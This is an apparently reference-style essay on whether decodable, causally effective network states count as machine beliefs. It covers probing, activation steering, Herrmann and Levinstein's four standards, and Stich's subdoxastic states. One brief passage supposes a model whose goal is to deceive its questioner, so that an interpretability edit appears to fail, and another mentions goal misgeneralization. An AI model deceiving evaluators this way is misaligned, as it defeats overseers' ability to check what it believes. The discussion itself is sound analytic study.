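# Whether the causal efficacy of a representation is enough to call it a machine belief

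## What a representation, an intervention and a belief are

Machine belief is a topic in both the philosophy of mind and mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations behind a neural network's outputs. Interpretability researchers can often read information off a network's internal states, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. They can then alter those states and watch the output change to match. People disagree about what such a result establishes. A state that carries information and steers behaviour does much of what a belief does in a person, but so do some states that few people would call beliefs. The disagreement matters in practice because predicting a trained agent requires working out both its goals and what it takes to be true, and an edit that changes its behaviour may have changed either one.

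### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The units are arranged in layers, and the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

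A language model is a network trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. For example, after "To be or not to", the model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce a longer text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

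Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through the layers in turn. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a second step processes each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total as a shared channel that lets later parts of the network use what earlier parts added. In the formulas below, h is this vector at one token and one layer.

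Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". A competent model puts "are" ahead of "is", so something inside it presumably registers that the subject is plural, in spite of the singular noun standing next to the gap. To look for that something, a researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records h for each, and trains a probe, a small separate model that takes h as its input and guesses the property. The simplest common kind is the linear probe:

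p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the subject is plural. If h had only two entries, say (1, 3), and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0, then w·h would be −1, p would be about 0.27, and the probe would classify the subject as singular. Training the probe changes w and b but not the language model.

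If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the property is decodable from h. This doesn't show that the network uses the property in its original task, though Belinkov (2021) observed in the review *Probing Classifiers* that researchers had taken good probe scores as evidence of several things, including how a network performs that task. Barez and colleagues give three ways a probe can succeed on a property that plays no part in the task. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may be flexible enough to fit noise. Researchers check for the last of these by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and comparing its accuracy with the accuracy on the real ones. This comparison can't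 detect leftover information, because that information is present in the activations.

Experiments support this worry. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the output of a vision network that counts objects in a picture. In the final layers, probes accurately read the count from the tokens for image patches containing objects, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same tokens held only weak traces of the count, but replacing them could change the answer. A probe score, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether the network relies on a state.

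### Changing the activations

The way to find out whether a network depends on a piece of information is to intervene: to change some activations partway through a run and let the rest of the computation go on from there. An activation edit adds a vector to h:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the change and the number α its size. Researchers often set v to the probe's own weights w, or to the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, such as sentences with plural and with singular subjects. In the toy case above, v = w and α = 0.5 change h from (1, 3) to (2, 2.5) and raise p from 0.27 to 0.82. A representation has causal efficacy when changing it changes the network's outputs or actions in the predicted way. Here, that would mean the language model now puts "are" where it would have put "is". The rise in p is not evidence of this, because adding a positive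 multiple of w to h always raises w·h.

Researchers can also remove information. Lasri and colleagues (2022), cited by Millière and Buckner, erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. A null result would have been harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold the same information in more than one place and can then work without the deleted copy.

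Edits of the form h + αv are rather blunt. By Barez and colleagues' account, one may shift several features at once, or bring about the expected output by a route that has little to do with how the network normally works. The edited vector may also be one that no real input would ever have produced. An interchange intervention avoids some of this by borrowing. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from the second run into the matching place in the first. (Many researchers call this activation patching, though that term also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them.)

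Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate the technique with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The first input is 17 + 25 and the second is 30 + 47. The hypothesis is that the model adds the way children learn to at school, and that certain activations hold the carried digit. That digit is 1 for the first sum, because 7 + 5 makes 12, and 0 for the second. The researchers then copy those activations from the second run into the first. If the activations hold only the carry, the model should answer 32, because the units digit is still 2 but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 with no carry. The correct answers to the two sums are 42 and 77, so the model would be unlikely to produce 32 unless the hypothesis is at least partly right.

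One pair proves little, so Mueller and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of many such pairs on which the network's answer matches the predicted one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, a method that uses the hypothesis to search for the carry reached 65 per cent in its best layer. That score is too high to dismiss, but it doesn't clearly confirm that the model has a single carried digit where the method looked.

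### Belief and its direction of fit

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. The content of a belief is a whole proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes decoding a concept from a network, such as *cat*, from decoding a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*, and notes that researchers can train probes to do either.

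Beliefs ordinarily tend to track the truth, and they guide action together with goals. They tend to track the truth because people mostly acquire them from evidence, as when someone sees rain through the window and comes to believe that it is raining. As an example of guiding action, Mandelbaum and Ballarini's Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. If she lacked either the thought or the want, she would have no reason to get up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses this point against attempts to define a belief by the behaviour it produces. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think that umbrellas keep the water off and would rather stay dry, so somebody who likes getting wet can hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home.

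Beliefs tend to track the truth, but it must be possible for them to be false. Millière and Buckner argue that a state that could never be wrong would be a mere effect of its cause. They also describe how one might detect a misrepresentation in a network. Suppose a model gives a plural verb to a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that an internal state misrepresented the subject. The argument still needs an account of what the state is supposed to indicate, which philosophers often look for in the learning history that produced it.

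Desires can have the same content as beliefs. Philosophers usually separate the two by direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to be made to match a desire. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) quotes the standard illustration, which is Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the man's list differs from his purchases, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's list differs from them, the mistake is in the detective's list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts other attitudes the same way, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

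The philosopher Michael Smith tried to explain this picture as a difference in causal role. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the subject has a perception with the content that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose the subject to make p true. Sobel and Copp object that a contrary appearance removes a belief only when the subject accepts the appearance. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry. But if Smith's account requires the subject to accept the appearance, it relies on belief to explain what beliefs are. Sobel and Copp's fair-weather fan is a counterexample to the account of desire, since her desire that a team win disappears once the team starts losing. The same difficulty would arise if we tested a network by feeding it contrary evidence and checking whether a decoded state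 disappears. A state that survives might be a goal, or it might be a belief in a system that has discounted the evidence.

Theories of belief also differ over what a belief is. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in inference and decision. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on many versions also to think and feel, as if it were true. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, assuming it is rational. An edited activation could itself be a belief only on the representationalist view. On the other two, it matters through its effect on the system's behaviour as a whole.

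Causal efficacy is therefore evidence about part of what people ordinarily mean by belief. It shows that a state affects action, but not whether the state tracks the truth or combines with goals to affect action. Millière and Buckner report a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, which sets four standards for a belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### An agent that turns left

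Suppose designers train a network to steer an agent through mazes to a prize. The agent comes to a junction with the prize in the right arm and a coin in the left, and it turns right. A researcher then adds αv to the network's activations at the same junction, and the agent turns left, as the researcher predicted.

The left turn is consistent with three explanations. The edit may have changed where the agent takes the prize to be, so that it still seeks the prize but goes to the wrong arm. It may have changed what the agent wants, so that it goes left for the coin while some part of the network still correctly registers the prize's position. Or it may have changed only the final choice of move, without affecting what the agent wants or where it takes the prize to be.

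Two tests can distinguish a false belief about where the prize is from a desire for the coin. The first is to swap the prize and the coin while leaving the edit in place. An agent that believes the prize is on the left will turn left again, this time correctly, while one that wants the coin will turn right. The second is to leave the maze unchanged and watch what the agent does at the end of the left arm. An agent with a false belief about the prize should turn round and look elsewhere, if the belief responds to evidence at all, while one that wanted the coin has reached its goal and has no reason to keep looking.

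The remedies also differ. Better information about the maze helps the mistaken agent do what its designers intended, but it only helps the coin-seeking agent find coins faster. Training alone can cause the second kind of failure, without any edit. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. If the coin was beside the prize in every training maze, the designers could not have told from the agent's successes which one it was seeking.

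## Four proposed standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

In the maze, a researcher can swap the prize and the coin and see which one the agent follows. A language model answering questions has no such prize, and nobody can say with much confidence what it is after. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024; published in *Minds and Machines* in 2025), starts from that difficulty. It proposes four standards that an internal state of a language model would have to meet before it made sense to treat that state as a belief.

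A state can meet the standards to different degrees, and there is no fixed threshold. The better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein judge a state both by what it does inside the model and by how much it helps people understand the model. A state that did everything a belief does, but that nobody could locate or read, would not qualify. They allow that language models may have no states of the required kind, in which case they think it would not be very useful to talk about a model's beliefs.

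### Why not simply offer the model a bet?

Economists and decision theorists have ways of measuring people's beliefs. To find out whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q, they can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. To get a number, they can ask for a credence x (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and pay by the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars from announcing 0.7, but only 0.70 from announcing 1. Announcing one's real credence always maximises the expected payment. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

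A language model can't collect the winnings from a bet, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Decision theorists can also reconstruct credences from a rich enough set of preferences, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models have stable preferences and consider the models' behaviour too limited to make up for this. Their judgment about behaviour now looks dated, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that obey the basic rules of probability.

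Researchers have limited behavioural evidence about language models, but they can read every activation in a model, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model then uses along with other information to determine its output. They recommend this search because of the evidence available for this kind of system, and they don't claim that every believer needs such a mechanism.

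Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts the next word, so it has no beliefs to find. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what training rewarded with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people track the truth in some areas as a by-product.

### Accuracy

Accuracy requires the decoded states to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. If the states are graded, the decoded credences should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule. For example, a probe might read "true" from the activations for "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" from those for "Penguins can fly". The reason for this standard is that language models perform well, and true beliefs ought to be part of the explanation. If a model's internal record of truth were poor and its errors made no difference to performance, an interpreter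 would gain nothing by calling the record a set of beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein support the accuracy standard with the principle of charity, which philosophers such as Donald Davidson used to explain how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Davidson's interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, since otherwise the interpreter couldn't connect the speaker's words to the world. The assumption covers obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not harder questions such as monetary policy. The accuracy standard is limited in the same way, so a model can meet it and still be wrong about a great deal.

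Herrmann and Levinstein require true beliefs rather than reasonable ones, though they admit that reasonableness might be more appealing philosophically. A model trained on a library of consistent falsehoods could be wrong about nearly everything, yet its conclusions might be reasonable given what it had read. David Lewis's version of charity also favors reasonableness, since Lewis would have us ascribe to a subject the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein choose truth because it does more to explain success and is easier to check. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good material on the internet. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text. They also treat true beliefs as a starting point, because once a method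 reliably finds those, researchers can use it to look for systematic errors.

This is a sensible way to calibrate an instrument, just as one checks a thermometer in melting ice before trusting it elsewhere. It shows that accuracy would be the wrong test for the deceived model, not that the model has no beliefs.

Truth and success are also less closely linked than the motive suggests. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman is writing about representation in general and takes no position on belief, but the example applies to belief too. Good performance is evidence of truth only on the points the performance depends on. A driver who reads a perfect map with the compass reversed will reliably go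 the wrong way, so an accurate state explains success only together with the way the system uses it.

Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, because it can only be tested on claims with settled answers. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into the dataset, though people would like to know whether a model believes it. On the claims that remain, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easily verified online, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that detects one of those properties instead of truth will score just as well. This problem has arisen in practice. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that an apparently accurate truth probe failed on negated sentences.

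### Coherence

The decoded states should also be coherent. If they are plain beliefs, they should be logically consistent or nearly so. If they are credences, they should obey the rules of probability, so that the credences in a claim and its negation add to 1 and the credence in "A and B" is never higher than the credence in A. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the method must work on logical combinations of claims. A method that reads the model's beliefs about "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also read its belief about the two joined by "and".

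Rewording a sentence should make no difference either. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement. If a probe returned 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other, we could not say what the model believed about the cup. This standard applies to both the model and the measurement, since a probe whose reading changes with the phrasing may be detecting the phrasing. Standard accounts of rational belief also require probabilistic coherence. Nobody expects perfect coherence, and people's own beliefs fall short of it.

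Coherence has the practical advantage that researchers can test for it without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should still add up to 1.

Coherence alone fails because of the same feature. If a novel made Paris a German city, a state that recorded what is true in the novel would rate "Paris is in Germany" at 1 and its negation at 0. It could satisfy every rule of logic without showing what the model takes to be true of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is the property of being true at some possible world. They also list "believed by most Westerners". Taken strictly, that property isn't coherent, since most Westerners presumably believe neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. A graded version, which averages people's credences, avoids this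 problem. If one person's credences in even and odd are 0.5 and 0.5, and another's are 0.8 and 0.2, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, which still add up to 1. Averaging coherent credences always gives coherent credences, so testing more logical combinations won't expose a state that tracks average opinion. Requiring accuracy as well rules out the novel, but average Western opinion may be right about most settled facts.

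All of this concerns a model's beliefs at a single moment. People's beliefs mostly persist from day to day, and they change in fairly predictable ways when people learn something. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E, and nothing stronger, should move to the credences they previously had conditional on E:

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

If you gave rain a probability of 0.3 this morning, and 0.9 supposing the street is wet, then on learning only that the street is wet you should move to 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether machine beliefs must meet any such standard for change over time. Philosophers agree less about these standards than about those for beliefs held at a single time, and researchers had not yet made sophisticated attempts to compare a model's decoded beliefs across times. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to demand stability while training is still changing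 the weights. Within one conversation, they think some stability may be reasonable, so that new information doesn't generally displace what the model already believed. They expect the question to matter more for models with lasting memory. As the proposal stands, a decoded "belief" could flip after every irrelevant remark and still meet the standards whenever someone measured it.

### Uniformity

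Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subject matters. If a probe reads truth from sentences about the sizes of numbers but not from sentences about the locations of cities, the state it reads fails the standard. A state also fails if it encodes truth along the same direction in the activations for both subjects but with the sign reversed for one, because a researcher would need to know when to flip the sign. The reason for the standard is that researchers most want to read a model's beliefs where they have no answers to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. A probe trained on cities and numbers is useful there only if the model encodes truth the same way in its judgments about people.

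Uniformity alone would count far too many states as beliefs. A state that registers whether a sentence is in the past tense might work equally well for sentences about cities, plants and numbers. It is also unclear whether existing models encode truth uniformly. Marks and Tegmark found that the apparent direction of truth differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a uniform code.

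Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which reflects what is convenient for the person measuring belief. On their view, a model that tracked truth with a different code for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also accept that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods. Probes for truth tend to work better at later layers as sentences grow more logically complex, perhaps because the model evaluates A and B separately before it evaluates the conjunction "A and B". If researchers could use a theory to work out which layer to read for each sentence, a method built on that theory could count as highly uniform even though its readings came from different layers.

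A model could go from failing the uniformity standard to meeting it without changing, because someone had invented a better probe. That is harmless for monitoring a model but odd in a test of whether the model believes anything, and a failure of uniformity is at least as much evidence about the probe as about the model. Beliefs about cities and about numbers could also combine in a single decision without sharing a code, since later layers could translate between different codes. Some philosophers hold that human belief is itself fragmented, with different contexts eliciting different beliefs from the same person. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probing is badly suited to discovering beliefs of that sort.

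### Use

The last standard requires the model to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when determining its output. Causal efficacy is only part of this. In an example invented by Herrmann and Levinstein, a prompt states that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you could bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep you dry. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, giving as its reason that it offers at least some temporary protection, that is evidence of use.

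The new answer is informative because it still makes sense given the wish to stay dry. If the model had recommended the apple or produced nonsense, the edit would have had an effect without showing that the edited state works as a belief. In a companion example, the edit is to the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50". When asked how to save money, the model then recommends the $75 record player over the $50 one "because it is cheaper". The recommendation still fits the goal of saving money, but it now relies on 75 being smaller than 50.

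A stricter version of the umbrella test would also vary the goal, by telling the model that the user wants to get wet. If the edit changed what the model takes to be true about umbrellas, the model should now prefer the umbrella or the apple to the newspaper, because it would treat the newspaper as the only one of the three that keeps any rain off. If the edit only made the word "newspaper" more likely, the model should still recommend the newspaper.

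The example also skips the hard step of finding where in the computation the model uses the fact. The sentence about umbrellas never appears in the prompt, so an experimenter would have no activation for that sentence to edit. In the experiment by Marks and Tegmark that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, the statement was in the prompt and the model had to label it true or false. This tests how the model reports on a statement rather than how it acts on one.

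In both invented examples the prompt supplies the model's goal, but usually nothing does. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it takes Lyon to be in Spain, and then asks which country Lyon is in. A truthful model would answer Spain. A model whose goal was to deceive the questioner would avoid Spain and might well answer France, which would make it look as if the edit had failed. Herrmann and Levinstein make the general point that more true beliefs would help both honest and deceptive models, though the two would behave quite differently. Without knowing a model's goals, one cannot say what a changed belief should make it do. They describe the model's overall algorithm as opaque and say that comprehensive tests for use don't yet exist.

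Guessing a model's goals from its behaviour is difficult because any behaviour can look rational if one is free to attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. Wilder makes this point in *do llms have beliefs* and concludes that attribution needs some normative standard. Charity is one way to supply it. If we assume the model is probably right about where Lyon is, a wrong answer is better evidence about its aims.

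Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, measured all four standards and counted use as met when steering activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. This test establishes causal efficacy but omits the original requirement that the representation play the role appropriate for belief. Yetman finds that wording too vague and would instead require the state to play a part in the mechanism behind robust behaviour related to what it represents. This is more precise, but it is a condition on representations in general, so meeting it does not show that a state is a belief.

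Friedman and Duede describe a rival to belief, acceptance, that might meet all four standards. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may plan a whole defence on the assumption that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Her assumption shapes what she does, must cohere with her other assumptions, and may extend to many subjects. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. A single edit followed by a single changed answer can't distinguish the two in a model. A researcher would have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see which of them changed the state.

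### The easier case of grammatical number

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had already proposed similar tests for linguistic properties in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a subject is plural, if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

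A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher edits the activations to make the property harder to read, while leaving other information alone, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose the property is grammatical number, and a model predicting the verb after "the man with the children" gives "is" 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the edit. If the edit changes both to 50 per cent, the model was relying on the information about number. If the edit instead produces 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the prediction may be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the result is no evidence that the model used that information.

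The hard part is leaving other information alone, because an edit can change several features at once, and one of the others might cause the even split. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their readings barely change, though in practice nobody can check every property.

The test for misrepresentation works like correcting a verb by shifting the model's representation of a misread subject towards "singular". Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. Shifting the activations towards "noun" should then make it rate the sentence as more grammatical.

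Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion with their accuracy standard, and her use criterion with their own. The first match is rough because Harding's notion of information is statistical, so a signal that was always wrong would carry as much information as one that was always right. Herrmann and Levinstein regard a separate criterion of misrepresentation as redundant, because any state that tags sentences as true can tag a false sentence as true. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's scheme.

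Use is easier to test for grammatical number than for belief because the expected result is known in advance. An edit from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", regardless of what else the model is doing. Harding also fixes the task before testing, so she can define what counts as worse output. A belief about umbrellas has no single task of this kind, since it might matter to packing a bag, writing a story or misleading a customer. Yetman objects to tying representation to a task even for linguistic representations, because having a map of Toronto should help explain every journey across the city, not just one. It is hard to give up this generality for belief, because the same belief is supposed to serve many different goals.

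A state that registers a plural subject could satisfy all three of Harding's criteria, but it would still be strange to say that the model believes the subject is plural. People seem to have states like this too, which help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. The philosopher Stephen Stich called them subdoxastic.

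## States that guide human behaviour without being beliefs

People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but they can't acquire all of them that way without arguing in a circle or going back for ever. If a pig comes into view a few metres away, you normally just come to believe that there is a pig nearby, without working it out. Some process in your nervous system must still lead from the light on your retinas to that belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) gives three examples of the subdoxastic states involved in this process.

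Stich's first example is grammar. After seeing a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people with no training in linguistics can sort new ones very consistently, but they can't say how they do it. Their judgement presumably draws on information about the language they picked up while learning to talk. Stich supposes for the sake of the example that the brain stores some of this information as rules, although he suspects that it doesn't. He says that even if it did, ordinary speakers would not believe the rules.

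The second example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception, in which he showed each eye a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots. When the two grids were identical, viewers saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one grid sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or the ears. Because the dots were random, the only clue to depth was binocular disparity, the mismatch between the two eyes' images. The viewers' visual systems must have registered this disparity, but the viewers could report only that some dots looked nearer.

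In the third example, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman, identical except that retouching had enlarged her pupils in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that one, though most could not identify any difference between the two.

In each case an inner state affects what people think and say. Julesz could make a patch appear nearer or farther by moving dots. If causal efficacy were enough for belief, everyone with two working eyes would have many beliefs about the positions of images on their retinas.

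### Access to consciousness and inferential integration

Stich thinks beliefs have two marks that these states lack. One is access to consciousness. An adult who believes something will generally say so if asked, provided they are attentive and cooperative, and can usually also report whether they believe it. Even someone who is paralysed or intends to lie will normally be aware of the answer when asked. People have no such access to binocular disparity or to the stored rules of their grammar. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, because some mechanism is supposed to block access that the person would otherwise have. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature inaccessible to awareness.

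The other mark is inferential integration, which means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, someone who believes p and then learns that if p then q may well conclude q, whatever p and q are about.

To see how a subdoxastic state differs from a belief, let d be the claim that a dot falls slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot does on the right. A viewer's visual system registers d, and the viewer judges that the dot looks nearer. A technician then tells the viewer, "If d, then the projector is out of line." The viewer believes the technician but draws no conclusion about the projector. An optician who had measured the same displacement with an instrument would immediately conclude that the projector is out of line. The optician could also have come to believe d in many other ways, such as hearing it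 from a colleague. Stich thinks that most likely no belief could lead by inference to the visual state. That state can lead directly only to judgements about how near things look, and perhaps to a few others about the visual scene.

Stich makes the same point about grammar. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule r holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that r holds, even wrongly, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but you won't if your brain merely stores r.

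Stich can still say that the visual system represents d. On his account, a state represents a claim if it resembles the belief in that claim in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes, its role in inference or its other effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance, so it is much easier for a state to be a representation than a belief.

### Harman's objection

In *Thought* (1973), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave an argument that seems to abolish the distinction. People judge distance from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. Harman found it natural to call this inference, just as we say that computers infer things, and he traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. Since a perceiver uses these stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, he concluded that there is some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

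Stich largely agrees with Harman that perception involves inference, though he thinks the question should be settled by how closely the process resembles ordinary reasoning, not by whether the word "inference" sounds natural. He rejects Harman's other premise, that only beliefs can enter into inference. If perception involves inference down to the retina, he would conclude that states other than beliefs can enter into it.

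Stich argues that the old boundary is more than a matter of words because it separates states that differ psychologically. Anyone who called them all beliefs would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with. He also asks what Harman's perceiver is supposed to believe. Harman rejects the obvious answer, that their retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinal nerves. Harman says instead that the stimulations are representations that may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that any sentence proposed as the content would credit the perceiver with a belief they couldn't report and could hardly use. If the state isn't a belief, its content needn't be mysterious, because it can represent something quite ordinary without the perceiver believing it.

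This seems right, but Harman's argument shows at most that the two kinds of state take part in similar processes. They could still differ greatly in what else they can do.

### Is integration a matter of degree, and is consciousness needed?

Stich describes subdoxastic states as "largely" isolated, with a "comparatively limited" range of inferences, but he doesn't say how integrated a state must be to count as a belief. People don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs either. Borderline cases are therefore likely, and the men's response to Hess's photographs may be one. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so they came close to having conscious access. Stich admits that the intuition that the men lacked a belief is weakest here.

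Stich classifies the state that registers the pupils as subdoxastic, not as a belief. On his account, asking one of Hess's subjects about the pupils prompts him to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name while she is thinking of something else brings to mind a belief she already had. Stich prefers this description because the subject's state was inferentially isolated before the question. A man who believed that both the pupils and the earlobes were larger in one photograph might infer that several features were larger. One of Hess's subjects who had noticed only the earlobes would be unlikely to infer this, even though his visual system had registered the pupils.

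Integration therefore decides the hardest of Stich's three cases, which suggests that it is the more important mark. He still regards access as central to the ordinary concept of belief. To test which matters more, he would need an example of a state that combines freely with a person's other beliefs but is by nature closed to awareness, and he gives none. He ends by asking why the two marks occur together and guesses that it is not a coincidence. Even if some mechanism links them in people, other systems may lack it. An experimenter can test a system for integration and for the ability to report without first settling whether it is conscious, but a report alone would not show that a conscious experience accompanied it.

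### The soprano and the glass

Fred Dretske raised a different problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but they would have done so even if her words had meant nothing. This is true even if she happened to be singing "let this glass break". A brain state could likewise have content and cause behaviour without the content making any difference to the effect. Dretske thought beliefs must cause behaviour partly because of what they mean. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as saying that a theory which doesn't make meaning causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset".

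Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to explain how meaning could be relevant. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a thermostat wired to a garage door. On a warm day the metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and starts the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause of the door's opening, but it doesn't explain why the owner connected the thermostat to the door and not to the furnace. Whatever does explain that is the structuring cause, perhaps his wish to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

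In Dretske's account, content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. Consider a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. From the start, some state C in its brain occurs when the light is on and so indicates the light. At first C has no effect on pressing. As the rat learns, C comes to cause the movement because it indicates the light. If the food had not depended on the light, this connection would not have formed. Dretske says that once learning has given C control over the movement for this reason, C has the function of indicating the light, represents it, and counts as a belief or at least a proto-belief. The rat also needs a desire, since it won't press if it isn't hungry.

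Critics have doubted that Dretske's theory extends to much of what people do. Melnyk objected that it couldn't account for novel behaviour. Dretske (1996) replied in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* that he hadn't extended it that far, but that it could be extended. *Content, intention, and explanation* grants that the theory may explain single actions but argues that it has trouble explaining long sequences of behaviour whose parts contribute to a common goal. Lockery and Stich conclude that the theory fits what is known about conditioning in animals but misses necessary features of representation in people.

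*Dretske and the causality of reasons* questions whether explanations of action need the kind of cause that Dretske requires. In one example, the author posts a letter for his wife because he happens to be leaving to visit a friend. The visit helps explain why he posted it, but it isn't that kind of cause. The paper also notes that Dutch uses different words for "because" when explaining what a thermostat does and why a duke stands up for a queen. These examples are good reasons to think that explanations of action come in several kinds, but they don't show that a belief could guide action if its content made no difference to what the person did.

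### What would count as evidence

Stich and Dretske suggest two requirements beyond causal efficacy. The first, content-relevance, is that a state has its effects because of what it represents. The second, integration, is that the state can combine with many others to yield new conclusions. Together they help specify the role that the use standard leaves vague.

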